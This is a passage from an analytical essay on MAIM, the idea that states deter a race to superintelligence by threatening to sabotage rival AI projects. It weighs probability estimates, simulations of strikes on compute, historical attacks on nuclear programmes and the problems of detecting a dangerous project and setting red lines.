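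Someone could accept the descriptive claim but reject the normative one. They might expect China to sabotage American projects and conclude that the United States should harden them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists three judgements on which the normative claim depends: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

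### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has also tried to estimate the probability that the descriptive claim is true. He assumes that the United States leads and China trails, but notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia may have more reason to strike because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

He estimates about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

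He is not certain of any of the premises, for a different reason in each case. Chinese officials may find talk of decisive superiority too speculative. A government that sees the logic of striking may still find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. American leaders may regard backing down as weakness, though he thinks most of the public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance.

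| Premise changed | Delaney's credence | Overall, if 20 points lower | Overall, if 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment | 70% | 18% | 32% |
| China strikes and causes the delay | 60% | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 17% | 34% |
| All three together | | 8% | 58% |

No single change of this size makes MAIM more likely than not, but someone moderately more confident in all three premises would consider it probable.

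In the terms used here, Delaney's 60% for China's action combines the probability that China strikes with the probability p that the strike succeeds, where success means a delay of six months. If p were 0.75, China would have to be 80% likely to strike. If p were below 0.6, the 60% figure would be impossible even if China were certain to strike. The strike cost enters through China's fear of escalation, which Delaney gives as a main reason China might hold back. He also says the United States might not back down because attacks might fail to constrain American development, so doubts about p affect two of the three credences.

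Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17% that China carries out an effective strike and the United States does not back down. The chance of an effective strike is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the United States does not back down in two-fifths of those cases. This outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the 25% outcome that supporters of MAIM hope will follow an attack.

Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent" before multiplying his credences in them. The multiplication is correct whether or not they are independent, because he states each credence on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Independence matters when someone changes one credence and leaves the others alone, as in the table.

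That shortcut is doubtful here because, as Delaney himself points out, China is less likely to strike if it expects a strong American response. Suppose the United States makes a believable promise to retaliate, and the chance that it backs down drops from 60% to 30%. With the other credences fixed, the overall figure is 13%. If the promise also reduces the chance of an effective Chinese strike to 40%, the figure is 8%.

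Uncertainty about p can instead raise the overall figure. Suppose AI projects are equally likely to prove easy or hard to sabotage. If they are easy, China carries out an effective strike with probability 0.9 and the United States would back down with probability 0.8. If they are hard, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. Both average 0.6, as in Delaney's estimate, but the chance that both happen is 0.42 instead of 0.36, which raises the overall figure to 29%. The correction applies only if his 60% for the United States backing down doesn't already account for what an effective strike would reveal about p.

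A larger problem is that the calculation covers only cases in which China attacks. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, there would be no attack to cause a delay, so Delaney's premise about China's action would be false as he defines it. He mentions that a United States that expected to back down might do best not to race visibly at all, but his 25% estimate does not account for this. The estimate is better read as the chance that sabotage happens and works than as the chance that deterrence works.

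### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

A MAIM strike is supposed to prevent harm by hitting a rival's project before it is complete, whereas retaliation under mutual assured destruction comes after the harm and cannot undo it.

MAIM's threat is more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that nuclear weapons have already devastated gains little by devastating its attacker, whereas a lagging country that stops a dangerous AI project avoids an expected loss. But MAIM's penalty is far smaller, because a leading country that loses its project suffers some damage but survives.

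In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney treat MAIM only as a prediction and compare it with nuclear deterrence feature by feature. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because the triggering act is unmistakable, the victim sees it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive for a retaliation that is almost certain to get through. The weapons also stay under their owners' control, and everyone understands the arrangement. They conclude that AI has no equally clear trigger, warning, attribution or shared understanding. They are unsure whether the ability to retaliate would survive, whether sabotage would succeed and whether states could keep control of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also discusses the lack of warning.

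Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. MAIM does not require retaliation, because rivals disrupt a project when they come to see it as an imminent threat. It does not require identifying the saboteur either, since the risk of sabotage can itself discourage racing. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call preemption, though Gray would probably call them prevention. Hendrycks had said in the interview with Frazier that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion to nuclear deterrence. Adam Khoja, his co-author and colleague at the Center, thinks their reply perhaps makes the case better than the original paper did.

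The reply answers the objections about surviving a first strike and about attribution. If covert sabotage stops a project, the leader loses the project whoever was responsible, and anonymity probably lowers c. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no apparent reason gives no such warning. The laggard would struggle to hide its part in an attack and also use the attack as a warning.

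The objections about p and c don't depend on the nuclear comparison, so they still hold. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a leader could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and that a laggard unsure of success may not dare to strike. They add that the leader can deter a strike, and they read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

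Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat for the opposite purpose. They note that no rival has taken down the US power grid, although nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They infer that threats can deter without precise red lines. If they are right, a vague American threat might also deter China from sabotaging data centres, so the example supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument at least as well as Hendrycks and Khoja's.

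Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so even a credible threat might not stop a rival. The small model gives the same result when h is 0, because the deterrence threshold is then 1 and the leader races unless a strike is certain to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the leader races. Threats aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion could push the leader towards less dangerous methods. To protect itself, the leader would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. The argument about spending is somewhat persuasive, because in the small model, protection that lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5 was worth only 10 to the leader. If the defences cost more than that, the leader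 would do better to hold back.

They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers present in any race for superintelligence. States would spy on each other, panic and consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named the practice. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the motive to strike, but it does not justify every measure they recommend. A leader that follows their advice and leaves its project exposed could keep p high enough for rivals to strike, when better defences might have lowered p below the strike threshold.

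Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its projects and conceal their progress. This would raise the cost of a sabotage strike (c) and lower its probability of success (p). Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque and heavily defended race to bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Wildeford and Delaney accept that the alternative is risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation ladders.

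## What counts as a successful strike, and how likely success is

A strike can destroy a data centre and still fail if the leader rebuilds or moves its work elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney expect it would.

### Damage, delay and denial

People who call a strike successful may mean that it did the intended damage, that it delayed the project, or that it kept the leader from ever building superintelligence. A strike can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, a leader with spare capacity might lose a data centre for a year and fall only two weeks behind.

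The small model gives three different predictions for the same attack, depending on what counts as success. Suppose an attack has a 0.9 chance of wrecking its target, a 0.5 chance of delaying the project by a year and a 0.05 chance of ending it. If the success probability is set to 0.9, the leader holds back, because the model's deterrence threshold is 0.7. With 0.5, the leader races and the laggard strikes, and with 0.05, the laggard does nothing.

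The evidence for MAIM is mostly about damage, while Delaney's estimate is about delay. A standoff could last for years only if sabotage came close to denying progress, or if the laggard could keep causing delays. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions whether sabotage can deny progress at all, and gives this as one reason the threat may not be credible.

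A laggard may not need denial, however. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. A laggard that fears domination could therefore need only a delay long enough to close most of the gap. Delay does less for a laggard that fears loss of control, unless somebody uses the extra time to make the system safer.

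### Finding, hitting and outlasting repairs

A strike stops a project only if the laggard finds the project in time, the attack hits it, and the leader cannot replace its losses quickly. If the chances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. The steps need not be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

The product of the three chances can't exceed the smallest of them, so even with perfect intelligence and accuracy, this laggard would have only a 0.5 chance of stopping the project. For the product to reach 0.7, the three chances would have to average about 0.89. Better missiles would therefore do little to help a laggard whose rival can rebuild within weeks.

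The laggard and the leader also use different parts of the product. A laggard that has already found the project can leave out the first factor, so its p is 0.35, which is above the strike threshold of 0.2, and it strikes. The leader decides whether to race before it knows if the laggard will find the project, so it expects to be stopped with probability 0.28 and to suffer the damage h with probability 0.8. Racing is worth 50 × 0.72 − 0.8 × 15 = 24, so it races.

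The chance of a strike succeeding depends heavily on how many sites the project uses. Suppose the leader's chips are spread evenly over 30 sites, and the attack has a 0.9 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. If the laggard needs to destroy at least 27 sites, it succeeds about 65% of the time. If it needs to destroy all 30, it succeeds about 4% of the time. If the chance per site is 0.8, it destroys at least 27 only about 12% of the time. The success of a large strike is thus very sensitive to small errors in estimating how well each part will work, and a government planning one for the first time would have little basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.9.

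In practice, outcomes at the sites would be correlated. If one part of a coordinated attack surprises the defender, the others probably do too. This makes both very good and very bad results more likely than calculated.

### When a strike only buys time

In the small model, a successful strike removes the laggard's whole loss. If it averts only a fraction f of that loss, the expected saving falls from pqD to fpqD, and the strike threshold rises from c/(qD) to c/(fqD). With c = 10, qD = 50 and f = 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

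If the laggard's loss is proportional to its gap with the leader, a six-month delay removes a quarter of the loss (f = 0.25) for a laggard two years behind and all of it (f = 1) for one six months behind.

Delay also changes the leader's decision. If a successful strike removes the same fraction f of the leader's expected gain, racing is worth (1 − fp)qG − h, and the deterrence threshold becomes (1 − h/(qG))/f.

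| Fraction averted (f) | Strike threshold | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | None: the leader races even if p = 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | None: the leader races even if p = 1 |

When f is below 0.7, no single strike deters the leader, however reliable it is, but the laggard may still find one worthwhile as long as f is above 0.2. Temporary setbacks can therefore leave the laggard with a motive to attack even when the threat of a strike doesn't deter the leader, which is a problem for a regime meant to make strikes unnecessary.

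A laggard could try to get around this by promising to strike again whenever the leader recovers. Suppose each strike is certain to work, costs 10 and averts a quarter of the laggard's loss. Four strikes would save the laggard 50 and cost it 40. They would leave the leader with 60 of damage and no gain, so it would not race. But the promise is only barely credible. If each strike cost 13, the campaign would cost more than it saved, and the leader would know this.

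### A simulation of attacks on computing power

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how long military attacks on computing power (compute) would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. The attacker tries to keep the defender's "effective compute" below a target for as long as possible. Effective compute combines the amount of physical computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles effective compute without any new chips. The targets correspond to milestones such as superintelligence or an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

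The inputs include a forecast of the world's total compute and data on each country's share and how concentrated the compute is. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the strike because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access. A model of software progress then estimates how much this compute improves algorithms, since researchers need compute for their experiments. An attack removes part of the compute, and the delay is how much later the defender reaches the target than it would have without the attack.

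The author varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attack also hits the chip supply chain, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the defender then hands its remaining compute to one laboratory. A minimal strike hits either the largest data centres or the supply chain, and a medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker also destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online each month.

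#### Why lost compute comes back

An invented example shows why these attacks have such different effects. Suppose the defender has 100 units of compute, and chip factories would add 150 units in the first year and 300 in the second.

| Attack | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 550 |
| Destroys 90% of existing compute | 160 (36% lost) | 460 (16% lost) |
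| Halves chip production | 175 (30% lost) | 325 (41% lost) |
| Does both | 85 (66% lost) | 235 (57% lost) |
| Does both and keeps destroying 90% of new compute | 17.5 (93% lost) | 32.5 (94% lost) |

When compute is growing fast, most of the compute a project will have in two years does not exist yet, so no attack on today's data centres can damage it.

The simulation gives the same pattern. Destroying between 50% and 90% of existing compute barely changes the date of superintelligence. Attacking the supply chain instead causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. A medium strike does not raise this peak much, but its effect lasts longer, because a defender that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. The maximal strike works best by a wide margin. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so removing the last few per cent sets a project back the most.

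In every scenario, an attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by at most three years. The author's rough overall estimate is a delay of one to five years.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, which supports the emphasis on production. Replacing a data centre's chips could be much quicker, as long as the factories are still running and other buyers can wait.

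#### Giving the remaining chips to one laboratory

The defender can also recover by concentrating its compute in one company. In the simulation, the government gives 90% of all surviving and future compute to the leading company, which uses it only for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a minimal strike on the supply chain, the leading company can end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. The author's example is a blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into such a transfer.

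The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that one company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If a strike destroyed 70% of a country's compute, and a company that had held 25% of the total then controlled 90% of what survived, it would have 27% of the original total (0.9 × 30%), slightly more than it started with. A company that had held 40% would end up with about a third less than before.

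This offset counts against the strike only if the strike causes the government to take control of compute. The author also expects the fears that would prompt a strike to make governments take control anyway. If a government has already done so before the attack, the strike has its full effect. The transfer can also happen in the month of the attack in the simulation, which is quick for a change involving several large companies and their customers.

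#### Early strikes, late strikes and the two countries

An early strike does the most damage for the least effort, because there are fewer sites to hit and damage to chip production removes compute that the project will need later. Near the end of development, most of that compute is already in place, so an attacker has to hit the data centres. The author conservatively counts several dozen targets. But early on, governments have little evidence that the project is dangerous, and the author finds it hard to imagine them attacking on that basis.

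In the small model, p therefore falls while q rises. If p is 0.5 early on, when q is 0.25, p is above both thresholds and the threat of a strike deters the leader. If p has fallen to 0.2 by the last year, when q is 0.9, p is between the two thresholds, so the laggard strikes and the leader races anyway. With these numbers, a leader that did not believe the early threat would later face an attack that was unlikely to stop it.

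The author considers a disabling Chinese strike almost infeasible and an American one very difficult. The United States has far more compute than China, so China would have to hit many more sites, and its armed forces are less able to reach distant targets. An attack would also reduce China's own chip supply, because China depends heavily on legal and smuggled imports of American-designed chips. An American counterstrike would probably leave China further behind than before it attacked.

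This asymmetry is awkward for MAIM, which relies mainly on the state that is behind to make the threat. That state has more reason to strike but a lower success probability p, because the large computing capacity that gives the leader its advantage also makes that advantage hard to destroy.

#### What the simulation assumes

In the simulation, every strike destroys the chosen share of compute, which favors the attacker. The results therefore cover only replacement, the last factor in the product, and not whether an attacker could find and hit the sites.

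Other assumptions favour the defender. The defender keeps racing despite the attack and pays whatever it takes to stay on schedule, although the author acknowledges that investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to back expensive targets. The attacker targets only compute, so the model leaves out lasting damage to other parts of the project. Algorithms keep improving quickly, and improvements found at small scale work equally well at large scale. If that last assumption is too optimistic, physical compute matters more and each attack causes a longer delay.

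The author therefore confines the main conclusion to attacks on compute alone, and leaves open whether cyberattacks or economic pressure could deter better.

A strike might also leave the laggard in a worse position despite the delay. It would show the leader that the laggard is an immediate threat, and the leader would probably move its projects into protected sites under military control. If the leader later succeeded, it would have less reason to be generous. In the small model with p = 0.5, a strike stops being worthwhile if it raises the laggard's loss when a project survives from 100 to 160, because the expected loss after striking is then 0.25 × 160 + 10 = 50, the same as from waiting.

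### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical precedent for strikes meant to delay a technology. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor before it began operating. The raid was a complete success in terms of physical destruction.

The effect of Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor on Iraq's progress towards a bomb is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where there had been no firm one before, and that a decade later Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear capability. War and international inspections ended the programme in the 1990s. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, study attacks on nuclear facilities more broadly and find that they can delay a country's progress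 towards a bomb, directly by destroying facilities and indirectly by making foreign suppliers more reluctant to help.

These findings are compatible, since a raid can close one route to a weapon and strengthen the target's resolve to find another. In the small model, this would mean that q depends on whether the laggard strikes. Suppose a half-hearted project has a 0.2 chance of success, and a strike that fails to stop it provokes the leader into an effort with a 0.5 chance. The laggard's expected loss is then 20 if it waits and 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 35 if it strikes with p = 0.5. Provocation probably matters less against an AI project that already has all the money and talent it can use, but the leading projects today are private, and an attack could turn them into national ones.

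Stuxnet, a computer worm that analysts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow, which suggests that even a damaging attack may not delay a program for long. The case supports Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, because the plant's operators seem at first to have mistaken the sabotage for ordinary faults. A cyberattack also tends to reveal the weakness it used, which the defender can then repair, so a second attempt may be less likely to succeed.

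In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, put the setback at a few months. The Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. The estimates differ partly because they concern different things. Rebuilding wrecked enrichment halls takes years, but a country that still has highly enriched uranium may not need all of them. Inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of it.

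The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) lists command centres, air defences, missile sites and regime infrastructure among the targets, so the opening of that campaign adds little to the evidence on nuclear delay. The 2025 attack is more instructive, because governments with excellent intelligence, free to bomb with little opposition, still gave estimates that differed several-fold of how long they had delayed Iran's programme. A laggard considering a strike on an AI project would have to estimate the delay beforehand.

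AI projects differ from nuclear programmes in ways that could make a strike more or less effective. An AI project is easier to restore because a huge commercial market pays for new AI chips every year, whereas nuclear programmes grow slowly and rely on equipment with few other uses. But AI depends on a small number of advanced chip factories, so damage to production could last longer than damage to a single enrichment plant. A finished model, unlike uranium, is also easy to copy, so destroying the building that produced it achieves little once the leader has stored it in several places.

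The countries attacked also had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers faced weaker defences and feared retaliation far less than a laggard attacking a superpower would. Iran has been working on enrichment for decades, while a one-year delay may be most of the gap between the leading AI powers, so a strike that nuclear specialists would call a failure might be enough for an AI laggard that is close behind.

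### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran answered the February 2026 attack with drones and missiles, some of which hit data centres. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, said that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) lists the damage the company reported, including broken structures, loss of power and flooding from firefighting. Physical security at such sites is designed to stop intruders rather than missiles.

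Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project, and the sites were ordinary cloud facilities, but the attacks are still useful evidence of how long replacement takes. In the first days, Amazon estimated that restoring full power and connectivity would take at least a day, The National reported in *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). More than six months later, over 130 services were still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored five at each, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

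By mid-September, Amazon had been unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the Emirates, Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported. It gave no timetable, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a second Bahrain site was damaged in April. Amazon has since given up on recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved before the region went offline.

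A few drones put Amazon facilities out of action for more than half a year, but the damage to the company as a whole was much smaller. AP described the disruption as local and limited, because Amazon groups its data centres into separate zones that can take over from one another. Two of the three Emirati zones were badly impaired, while the third kept working. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing one data centre would matter little to Amazon, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity.

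The length of the outage probably overstates how long a determined state would take to recover. Amazon could send customers to other regions and had little reason to hurry back into a war zone, whereas a government in a race for superintelligence might rebuild at any price. But training a very large model may need far more chips in one place than an ordinary cloud service, so spare sites would be a poorer substitute. AI data centres are also bigger and easier to hit. Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. At that price, replacing the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion.

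Events in the Gulf are also a partial test of the simulation's assumption that construction continues after an attack. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects has generally continued, despite sporadic fighting and much higher insurance costs. Amazon and Microsoft still plan to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. But OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus, has not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to the Journal. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, compared the data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two is enough to scare off others.

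Most of this building relies on Gulf governments with money to spare and strong reasons to continue, so it may be better evidence of what a committed state would do than of what private investors would do. The target can also change as building continues. The Emirates are considering spreading the planned campus over several sites and putting some data centres underground, which would lower the chance of a hit in any later attack.

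## Detecting a dangerous project, and hiding or protecting one

Iran could damage Amazon's data centres without knowing what ran inside them, but a laggard that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence project needs to know that the project exists, how far it has come, and whether it is dangerous enough to justify a strike. Satellite images of large building sites help show that a project exists. Judging its progress and danger requires information about software and intentions, which are much harder to see from outside.

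### How doubt raises the strike threshold

In the small model, the laggard strikes if p exceeds c/(qD), where q is the chance that an unhindered project succeeds. So far both sides have used the same q, but a real laggard would have to rely on its own estimate. With c = 10 and D = 100, the threshold is 0.2 if the laggard puts q at 0.5. If it puts q at 0.1, the threshold is 1, so even a strike certain to work would only break even.

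Several modest doubts can combine into a large one. Suppose the laggard sees a 0.6 chance that a guarded campus houses a superintelligence project, a 0.5 chance that such a project would succeed, and a 0.8 chance that the leader would use the result against it. Its expected loss from waiting is then 24 instead of 50, and the strike threshold is 0.42. These doubts don't lower c, which is probably higher for a harmless campus than for a dangerous one because the attacker cannot justify the strike to other governments afterwards.

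The leader knows its own project better than the laggard does. If the project's true q is 0.5 and the laggard's estimate is 0.1, the leader can race unopposed, so it has a reason to play down its progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in the AI Frontiers essay on observability, expects states to spread disinformation for this purpose. But secrecy can backfire, because a laggard that can see nothing may assume the worst, put q at 0.9 and strike at any p above 0.11.

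### False alarms and missed projects

Arnold gives a hypothetical false positive in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and launches sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

False positives are likely to be common if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 1 in 20 of the leader's large computing projects is dangerous, and the laggard's intelligence services flag about 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about 32% of the flagged projects would be dangerous. At p = 0.8, the laggard finds a strike worthwhile once it is more than 25% sure that a project is dangerous. It would therefore strike every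 flagged project, and about two-thirds of its strikes would hit harmless ones. If the services flagged 20% of harmless projects, only 19% of the flagged projects would be dangerous, and the laggard would never strike.

Detection errors also weaken the leader's reason to hold back. When p is 0.8, a leader that races has a 90% chance of suffering a strike, which leaves it with −5, and a 10% chance of escaping notice, which leaves it with 50, for an average of 0.5. If it holds back, it still has a 10% chance of suffering a mistaken strike, which leaves it with −15, for an average of −1.5, so it races. If the laggard caught 95% of dangerous projects and flagged only 5% of harmless ones, racing would average −2.25 and holding back −0.75, so the leader would hold back.

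It is unclear how accurate the intelligence would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an optimistic view, in which China could track an American project through its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity, and would probably realise that superintelligence was near. Barnett and Scher suggest watching for experts who disappear from public view or stop publishing. Such signs are better evidence of a project's size than of its progress. Barnett and Scher leave open whether a rival could tell what a data centre is computing, for instance by monitoring the power grid nearby.

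Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than superintelligence would be. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of a secret Soviet atomic test in the days and weeks after it. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials did not believe that their monopoly had ended. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave any comparable trace, and people may take some time to agree that it exists.

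### MIRI's seven conditions

The MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line. The leader must be unable to take the unwanted step without crossing it, and the laggard must be able to monitor it and to communicate it clearly. Fourth and fifth, the laggard's ability and will to carry out the threat must be credible. Sixth, the threatened loss must exceed the leader's possible gain. Seventh, the leader must respond to incentives.

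The essay applies these conditions to the red line that Hendrycks has suggested, which is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. This step is hard to separate from other progress because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, so a test showing that it is harmless may soon be out of date. A red line that covered every route to automated research would also cover much ordinary AI development, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to continue.

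Monitoring is difficult even for the developers, who cannot predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to gain the right to inspect each other's projects by threatening sabotage. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the lagging state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The alternative is to threaten targets that have no clear link to dangerous AI until the leading state allows inspections, and states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

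This circularity is not complete, because a laggard can count large data centres without anyone's permission. It could start with a crude threat based on what it can see and use that to bargain for better access. This threat would cause more false alarms in the meantime.

Clear communication is difficult when a state uses "salami slicing", advancing in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. AI already speeds up AI research to some degree, and MIRI's essay predicts that the speed-up will grow smoothly. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether red lines for automated research are a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another interviewee said that the more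 concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the underlying danger.

Even a clear and visible line is useless if rivals have no time to act on it. They have to notice and respond within what Barnett and Scher call the "breakout time", which is how long a state needs to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If the line is automated research, the leader crosses it only when AIs are already doing the research, and MIRI doubts in its essay that any government could watch closely enough and react fast enough.

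The essay is also sceptical that the laggard could carry out its threat. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they can notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep advancing, but more slowly. The exercises are weak evidence because the players are also guessing about the effects of sabotage, and the essay acknowledges that the sample is small.

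The seventh condition could favour deterrence. The small model assumes that the leader cares only about its average payoff. A cautious government might give up a project with a high risk of failure even if racing had the higher average payoff, which would lower the deterrence threshold. But according to the essay, fear of a rival could also make leaders take risks they would normally refuse.

As a remedy, MIRI proposes drawing the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to detect and would leave more time to respond, but an earlier line would also forgo or delay some benefits of advanced AI. In the small model, q is low when a project is at an early stage, and at q = 0.1 the laggard would not strike even if success were certain. An early red line would therefore be credible only if the strike cost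 much less than 10, perhaps because a treaty had made enforcement legitimate, or if the laggard feared superintelligence far more. With D = 500, the threshold would be back at 0.2.

### Deterrence without a precise red line

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection about time that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think is long enough for rivals to intervene. If it isn't, they say, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines with a wider margin. This is close to MIRI's remedy, but they still expect the threat of sabotage to bring about the inspections.

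They also defend imprecise red lines by comparing them to laws, which often forbid what is not "reasonable" without defining the word and still influence behaviour. But they accept that a threat to attack at "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. They want states to start with a loose red line and clarify it through continuing talks.

Delaney lists similar arguments. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew no country ever would. He also expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits lie and leave time to negotiate.

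#### Steady growth in computing power

Suppose the leader adds data centres a few at a time, and each addition raises q a little. If p is 0.5, the laggard strikes once q exceeds c/(pD), which is c/50. If the leader knows that c is 20, it will expand until q is just under 0.4, when its project is worth almost 40.

Now suppose the leader knows only that c is between 5 and 20, with all values equally likely, so the line is between q = 0.1 and q = 0.4. The leader has reached 0.2 without an attack and is considering a move to 0.25. The move would add 5 to the project's value, but there is a 25% chance that it would cross the line, and a strike would leave the leader with −2.5 instead of 20. The move is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 18%, so the leader stays at 0.2. If the leader had known that the line was at 0.4, it could have gone twice as far.

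Too much ambiguity has the opposite effect. If c could be anywhere from 5 to 30, the line could be as high as 0.6, and the same step would carry a risk of only 12.5%, so the leader would take it. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a red line can be loose but not arbitrarily vague.

Deterrence is easier when a project grows steadily, because the laggard can see the data centres and has time to respond. Salami slicing, or advancing in small steps, is risky for a leader that does not know which step will bring an attack. But the leader must still believe that some step will bring one, and it is less likely to believe this after taking many steps without any response.

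#### A sudden algorithmic advance

Suppose instead that a new algorithm raises the project's true q from 0.1 to 0.9 within weeks, without any new chips. The laggard is watching data centres, so its estimate of q stays at 0.1 and it does nothing. Ambiguity about the line helps little, because the leader's uncertainty about where it lies matters less when the leader expects to cross it unseen. If the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the laggard will notice and strike, racing is worth about 64 to it even at p = 0.8.

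Gradual escalation also takes time. Suppose the laggard needs two months to notice and confirm the advance, one month to try covert sabotage and see whether it worked, and another month to launch an open cyberattack. A year-long recursion leaves time for all of this, but a three-month recursion would end before the cyberattack, so a laggard that expects a short one may skip covert sabotage.

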